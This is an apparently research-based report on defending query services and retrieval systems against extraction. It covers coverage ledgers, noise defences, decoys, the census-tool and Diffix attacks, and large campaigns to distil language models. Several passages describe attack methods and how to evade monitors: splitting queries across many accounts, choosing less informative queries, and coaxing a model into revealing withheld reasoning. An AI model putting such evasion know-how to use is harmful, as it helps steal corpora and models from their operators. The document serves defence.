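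Suppose a lender's decision tree uses two features, each ranging from 0 to 10. It rejects applicants whose first feature is below 4 and approves the rest. The two classes are equally common, and the rejection region has an area of 40 while the approval region has an area of 60.

| User's queries so far | Share of rejection area | Share of approval area | Extraction status |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (3, 7), (5, 1) and (9, 4) | 10/40 = 25% | 12/60 = 20% | 22.5% |
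| The same, plus (2, 5) | 25% | 20% | 22.5% |
| The same, plus (8, 9) | 25% | 32/60 = 53% | 39% |

The query at (2, 5) adds nothing because it lies inside a rectangle the user has already covered, while the one at (8, 9) extends a rectangle. Like this measure, a coverage ledger accumulates over a user's whole history, doesn't count repeats and never falls. The ledger has to count each chunk separately, though, because reading two chunks doesn't let a user deduce the contents of the chunks between them. The weights pᵢ could also be useful in a ledger, where an operator could give a chunk about a rare repair more weight than a public notice.

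Kesarwani and his co-authors tested the monitor with simulated attacks on decision trees trained on tax records, survey answers and similar data. The coverage estimate roughly followed the accuracy of the copied model. In one test, ten attackers each sent 1,000 queries. The estimated extraction status was 28% for a single attacker, 51% for three together and 69% for five. The total grows more slowly than the number of attackers because their coverage partly overlaps.

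Checking every possible group of five among 10,000 accounts would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. The monitor instead starts with the user who has the highest coverage and repeatedly adds the user who increases the group's coverage most, which takes about 50,000 comparisons. A RAG operator could apply this procedure directly to exposure ledgers. However, the group with the highest joint coverage might be five heavy users who aren't working together. The experiments simulated only attackers, so they can't show how many honest users a given threshold would flag.

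*A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) presents an extraction attack and speculates that a coverage monitor might detect it. The paper suggests that an informed attacker could evade the monitor by choosing less informative queries and covering only a limited part of the input space. The attacker would presumably end up with a worse copy of the model.

### Coverage with honest users in the test

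A later experiment, in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023), did include honest users. It tested a defence for image encoders, which turn pictures into embeddings that customers use to build their own classifiers. B4B divides the embedding space into 4,096 buckets, so that similar pictures often share one, and tracks how many buckets each user has reached. After 50,000 queries, users with one ordinary task, such as recognising items of clothing, had reached less than 30% of the buckets. Queries from ImageNet, a much more varied collection, reached about 80% after around 100,000.

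B4B adds noise to the embeddings instead of refusing queries, and the amount of noise rises steeply with coverage. The table shows how accurately classifiers built on the original encoder or on a stolen copy sort images into the ten categories of CIFAR-10.

| User | Without B4B | With B4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Extractor with 50,000 queries | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Extractor with 100,000 queries | 68.1% | 12.0% |

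With B4B, sending more queries made the stolen copy worse, because the added noise outweighed the extra information. Splitting the attack across accounts helped, but the copies were still poor. An extractor who divided 100,000 queries between two accounts reached 39.6%, and one who used six accounts reached 26.6%. B4B transforms each account's embeddings differently, so the extractor has to use some queries to align them before combining the results.

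These results are the best evidence that coverage can separate extractors from ordinary users, but only the coverage tracking carries over to RAG. An extractor can combine text answers from several accounts without aligning them, and adding noise to a repair instruction would ruin it. The honest users in the test also had one narrow task each. A trainee nurse who reads widely would be harder to distinguish from an extractor.

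### Diverting an extractor instead of refusing

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, June 2026) presents Knowledge Trap, a defence that protects a large language model from someone who wants to train a copy on its answers. For each subject area, Dai and Dong prepared 1,500 topics that are accurate but almost useless to the copy, such as medicine's abandoned theory of bodily humours. When a session looks suspicious, the system still answers normally but adds a sentence mentioning one of these topics. A program that chooses its next question from the names in the last answer may then ask about that topic, and each useless topic leads to three more.

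In tests on medical, financial and legal questions, Knowledge Trap lowered the agreement between the copy and the original by a modest 6.2% on average, without reducing accuracy for ordinary users. Extractors can delay the effect by splitting their questions between sessions, and it is weaker against programs that don't use earlier answers to choose questions.

The suspicion score is crude. It starts at 0.20 and adds 0.15 for a query of at least eight tokens (words or parts of words), up to 0.15 for words such as "which" and "explain", and up to 0.35 as the session gets longer. The diversion begins above 0.60. A customer who asks "Which hotfix restores replication after the March update?" could reach 0.50 before session length is counted, and a long session would then push the score over the threshold. Diverting this customer by mistake does little harm, because the customer still gets the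 right answer with an odd sentence at the end. An operator could use diversion on evidence too weak to justify closing an account.

A RAG service could try something similar against IKEA, an extraction attack that searches for new concepts related to earlier replies. The decoy documents would use up the extractor's questions, whereas MemPot uses decoys to detect the extractor. These decoys would have to be plainly harmless, since a patient might mistake a remark about an abandoned treatment for advice.

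### Counting topics in a large corpus

Dubiński and his co-authors found that with too many buckets, almost every query fills a new one, so coverage measures little more than the number of queries. They also found that even a simple task fills most of the buckets when there are too few. A ledger that treats each chunk as a bucket has too many when the corpus is large, so IKEA's run on the medical corpus would barely raise the coverage score.

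An operator could also count the topics each user asks about. Suppose the medical entries fall into 100 topics of equal size and each question in the sweep falls in one at random. The sweep would touch about 47 topics after 64 questions and about 92 after 256. A patient with asthma might touch two or three. Counting topics could give an early warning, while the chunk ledger enforces the final limit. The topic count would still flag the nurse, and setting a threshold would require measuring how many topics ordinary users touch.

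An extractor who knew about the topic count could keep each account to a few subjects, but would then need more accounts to copy the whole corpus. An attacker who evades a similarity detector can still reach the original goal from one account. Tracking coverage therefore has an advantage, but nobody has measured how large it is for RAG. The detectors for image classifiers looked nearly perfect until researchers tested them against attackers who adapted, so a fair trial of a coverage ledger would need extractors who know the limit, divide the topics among several accounts and ask for the most valuable chunks first.

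## What deployed query systems have shown

Two statistical services, TableBuilder and Diffix, have a public record of attacks and repairs that goes back to 2018. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported large campaigns to copy their language models. These records show how attackers behave against real operators and what operators do with query histories, but they cannot provide detection rates for a RAG corpus because none of these services answers from one.

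### TableBuilder and its small, repeatable noise

TableBuilder is an online tool from the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) that counts people in census data. A user might ask how many 25-year-olds live in the Sydney suburb of Redfern. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) describes four protections. The interface allows only certain kinds of query, and it returns zero for very small counts. The tool adds a little random noise to all other counts. If two queries select exactly the same people, it adds the same noise to both, so repeating a query reveals nothing new.

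The attack gets around this last rule by dividing one group in two in many ways. Suppose 500 people fall into eleven age bands. The attacker asks how many are in some of the bands and how many are in the rest, then adds the two answers. The sum is 500 plus the noise in both answers. Each new division selects different people, so its answers have fresh noise. Eleven bands allow 1,023 divisions. If the noise is a whole number from −2 to 2, each sum has a variance of 4, and the average of 200 sums has a standard deviation of √(4/200), or about 0.14. Rounding that average almost always gives exactly 500.

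The method also recovers the small counts that the tool hides. The attacker works out the exact size of a large group with and without the small group, then subtracts, much as in a tracker attack.

For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar tested the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) noise algorithm on invented records instead of real census data. With 400 queries per count, or about 43,000 in total, they recovered all 107 counts in one column, including six hidden ones. They still recovered 104 with a quarter as many queries. The noise alone did not protect the counts, but the test could not show whether the ABS would have noticed so many queries to its real tool.

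According to Asghar and Kaafar, the ABS responded with plans to cap each user's queries, give unregistered guests only coarse data and monitor the usage logs. In a statement that March, ABS (2019) called the researchers' claims "incorrect and alarmist". It said that TableBuilder does not contain the whole census database and that staff check patterns of use for signs of an attack. In a second statement, in April, ABS (2019) mentioned new measures against the weakness and said it had not told the researchers about all its protections, so outsiders cannot test whether the undisclosed ones work well.

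The bureau has since kept the noise and relied more on identifying its users. The ABS's *Conditions of use* (2021) require people to register under their true identity and not share their logins. The ABS audits their use and can suspend them. It has not stated in these documents how many users it has flagged or how many flags were mistaken.

### Diffix and the promise of unlimited queries

Diffix, which the company Aircloak developed with the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, sits between an analyst and a database. *Diffix* (Francis, Probst Eide and Munz) describes a system meant to give analysts nearly accurate answers to as many queries as they like. The system adds noise to its answers, and the same query always gets the same noise.

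In the version of Diffix that Aircloak opened to attack in December 2017, each condition in a query, such as "age = 37", adds two pieces of noise to the answer. One depends only on the condition, and the other also depends on which people the whole query selects. A count with three conditions therefore has six pieces of noise, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the total noise has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4. Diffix also hides counts below a threshold that varies around four people.

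Aircloak offered up to $5,000 for a successful attack on its query system. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) tried to find out which loans in a Czech bank's table had a particular status. Their attack needed counts for random groups of clients. Listing the clients in each group would have taken many conditions and added too much noise, so they selected clients with a short arithmetic rule based on the digits of a number calculated from the client number. They then used linear programming, as in the reconstruction attacks that followed Dinur and Nissim's work. Using 3,500 queries for each of four sets of 73 to 142 loans, they correctly recovered the status of every loan in those sets.

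This attack required knowing the client numbers in advance, though a simulation suggested that an attacker could have inferred most of them. Aircloak reported fixing the weakness.

The attack in *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) needed far fewer queries because it used Diffix's noise as evidence. Part of that noise changes when a person enters or leaves the selected group. An attacker can get new samples of it by adding conditions that don't change the group, such as "age is not 15" in a database of adults. Comparing the samples shows whether the target is in the group, and so whether the target has a certain private attribute. On the team's own copy of Diffix, at most 32 queries per person were enough to attack 55% of the people in a dataset, with 92% accuracy. A query limit low enough to stop this attack would also stop most honest analysis.

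Aircloak responded to the first version of this work by saying that the attack's assumptions rarely held in the datasets the company had examined. The later 32-query attack automatically checks whether its assumptions hold.

Repairs and new attacks then alternated for several years. *QuerySnout* (2022) automated the search for attacks, and those it found matched or beat the ones designed by experts on both Diffix and TableBuilder. *QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) made the search 18 times faster and found ways around fixes that Diffix had already adopted.

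The designers eventually restricted the query language. In Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues' *Diffix Elm*, analysts can group and count records but cannot set conditions, which all known attacks of this type rely on. Stevanoski and colleagues consider the system much less useful because of this restriction, though it still allows unlimited queries. Elm also has a more permissive mode for trusted analysts, because the designers had found that many of their users did not want to identify anyone. The designers acknowledge that Diffix was never widely used, which they attribute to the difficulty of evaluating, installing and using it.

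### Why these operators did not rely on full auditing

Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues (2018) rejected differential privacy in *Diffix-Birch* because a privacy budget limits how many answers an analyst can get. An auditor that refuses queries would also have defeated the purpose of Diffix, because even an exact auditor eventually runs out of new answers to give.

The ABS has not explained in its statements why it monitors usage instead of checking every query against the full history. Asghar and Kaafar give several reasons why such a check would be hard to run. An attacker can scatter the revealing queries among innocent ones, or divide the group into three parts instead of two. An honest analyst comparing the numbers of men and women across occupations also sends much the same queries as an attacker trying to measure the noise. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer list the computation required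 and collusion as further problems.

A simple cap on queries is hard to set because nobody knows what number would be safe. When the noise was at most 2 in either direction, 100 queries per count removed most of it. Asghar and Kaafar calculate that noise must grow with the square root of the number of queries to resist their attack, so allowing four times as many queries would require twice the noise.

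Even operators with a formal privacy budget have found it hard to let it run out. Stevanoski and colleagues report that Amazon's data clean room and LinkedIn's Audience Engagements service reset their budgets every month, which can invalidate the privacy guarantee in the long run.

Gadotti and colleagues recommend monitoring the query stream as one of several layers of defence, and suspending and investigating accounts that look suspicious. They accept that a careful attacker could vary the queries and spread them over a long period to avoid detection. A RAG operator has fewer layers available, because noise would spoil the answers and a narrower query language would stop users from asking questions in plain words. The remaining options are vetted access, usage limits and monitoring.

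### Campaigns to copy language models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese companies distilling Claude, Anthropic's model, without permission. Together they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

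| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its published product plans |

The average is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Many of the prompts also looked harmless individually. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The campaign became visible when variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

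The companies reached Claude through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network operated more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but does not report how long detection took. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

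OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes a campaign whose earliest observed activity was in the first week of July, at most about thirteen weeks before publication. OpenAI detected the campaign at some point during that period, but it may have begun before the first observed activity. The operators also departed from ordinary use by manipulating the model into revealing reasoning that it normally withholds.

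Some of the copying went on for much longer. In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies and date their activity to at least late 2024. They describe software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one, and traffic spread over several providers so that none would see the whole pattern. The same month, the cybersecurity news site The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic was attributing campaigns to seven laboratories.

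These reports come from companies with a commercial interest, and Anthropic used its report to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The companies' attributions are hard to check. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking the campaign it reported to people at Moonshot. There is better evidence that the campaigns used many accounts, since both Anthropic and the agencies describe this. But the reports cover only campaigns that someone caught, so they can't be used to estimate what share operators detect.

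### The same accounts turned on a corpus

Copying a model takes a very large number of examples because the copy has to learn a general ability from them, whereas an extractor needs to retrieve each chunk of a finite corpus only once. At four chunks per question, 25,000 questions could in principle retrieve all of a 100,000-chunk corpus, which is less than 0.2% of the number of exchanges Anthropic counted.

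If a network of 20,000 accounts split those questions, each account would ask one or two. Even if repeated chunks tripled the number of questions, each account would ask about four and retrieve at most sixteen chunks, or 0.016% of the corpus. No coverage limit on individual accounts could detect this. The decoys in *MemPot* would also work poorly, because they needed seven to nine questions on average to expose IKEA.

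Collusion between accounts, which worried database theorists, is a practical problem for RAG services. Few services would let a stranger open 20,000 accounts, but if each account is limited to 10% of the corpus, ten accounts that each retrieve a different tenth could extract all of it.

Only some of Anthropic's signals would help a RAG operator. Distillation traffic was repetitive and concentrated on a few abilities, whereas an anchor-concept sweep avoids repetition and spreads across the corpus, so a classifier trained to spot distillation could easily miss it. Shared payment methods, synchronised timing and common network addresses don't depend on what the questions are about, so they could also link the accounts in a sweep. The operator could then add up how much of the corpus those accounts had covered together.

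Linking accounts causes problems when they belong to a reseller. The network that Anthropic described also served unrelated customers, so a group ledger would combine their questions with the extractor's, and suspending the group would cut off those customers too.

A copied model can often handle tasks for which it saw only similar examples, but a copied corpus lacks any document that the extractor never retrieved. Blocking the last part of a sweep is therefore still useful, particularly if the unusual documents are the valuable ones.

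### What real logs can reveal about ordinary users

The number of honest users a coverage limit would catch depends on how many questions the heaviest users ask and how widely those questions range. Anthropic contrasts the campaigns with normal usage but gives no figures for it, and the ABS gives none in its statements. The *HengHa* experiment used real visits to an online hosiery shop, but shopping for stockings is a poor guide to how people use a support desk or a medical assistant.

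An operator can learn more from its own logs, which it can use to bound the false positive rate of a coverage limit without labelling any accounts. Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts and has recorded every retrieved set for a year. The operator can replay the log, calculate each account's coverage and set the limit so that only the top ten accounts would have exceeded it. Some of those ten may be extractors, but at most ten are honest, so the false positive rate on that year's traffic is no more than about 0.1%.

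The operator cannot calculate the true positive rate from the same log without knowing how many of the other 9,990 are extractors. The limit may also be too high to be useful. If ten consultants have each read 30% of the corpus, a limit that spares nearly everyone would let an extractor take almost 30% too. The operator might then do better to approve the consultants individually and set a lower limit for everyone else.

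Shared accounts make query histories harder to interpret. The US agencies report that the copying companies bought premium subscriptions and shared them among teams of developers. Legitimate users in an office may also share a login, and their combined queries then look like a sweep. The ABS avoids this by forbidding shared logins. A RAG operator who wants meaningful histories would probably need the same rule.

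### What rate limits and account logs achieve

A rate limit slows copying without requiring any judgment about the user. If each account may ask 50 questions a day and each question retrieves four chunks, an account can receive at most 200 chunks a day. Copying 100,000 chunks would then take one account at least 500 days, or a hundred accounts at least five days.

This ceiling is firmer for retrieved text than any ceiling a query cap gives the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), because an answer from the ABS's TableBuilder can help reveal counts that the user never asked for directly.

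However, a daily limit ignores queries from previous days, so an extractor who asks 40 questions a day never reaches it, even though it stops the anxious asthma patient who asks 60 in one afternoon. Gadotti and colleagues suggest making suspicious queries slower or more expensive instead of refusing them. That would spare the patient as long as suspicion depended on more than the number of queries.

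Logs by account are useful even when nobody is watching them live, provided the operator keeps them. Gadotti and colleagues point out that an operator can review an account's past activity when researchers discover a new attack. Logs can't undo copying, but if a RAG log includes the retrieved sets, the operator can establish which chunks a suspended account could have copied. A hospital could then work out whose records may have been exposed, and a software vendor would have evidence for a legal claim.

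### The privacy cost of keeping histories

An operator that audits queries has to keep records about the people who make them. ABS's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2022) lists what the bureau holds on TableBuilder's users, including names, organisations, email addresses, phone numbers and street addresses. The system also records how each person uses it, and the ABS may check that record against the conditions of use.

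The assessment applies the Australian Privacy Principles, which bind the ABS under the Privacy Act 1988. Users must know that the ABS collects this information and why. The assessment found the ABS compliant but recommended reviewing the conditions of use to make sure people understand them. The ABS must also keep the information secure and destroy what it no longer needs. The principles normally allow people to remain anonymous or use a pseudonym, but the ABS concluded that this was impracticable for TableBuilder, so users give up anonymity as well as the privacy of their queries.

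A RAG query history can be more sensitive than a list of census tables. Someone who asks a clinic's assistant about night-time wheezing, inhalers and cats has more or less disclosed a diagnosis, and a lawyer's questions may reveal which takeover a client is planning. The operator could delete the text of the questions after a few days and keep only the exposure ledger, which needs only chunk numbers, but the ledger can still reveal sensitive information. If chunks 1 to 4 are all about asthma, a ledger that lists them also reveals the patient's illness.

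Deleting the ledger would remove that risk, but it would also reset a patient extractor's allowance. An operator could keep the ledger under random account codes and store the key that links codes to names separately, so that staff look up a name only after an alert. The history would still exist, though, and anyone who stole both files could link it to names.
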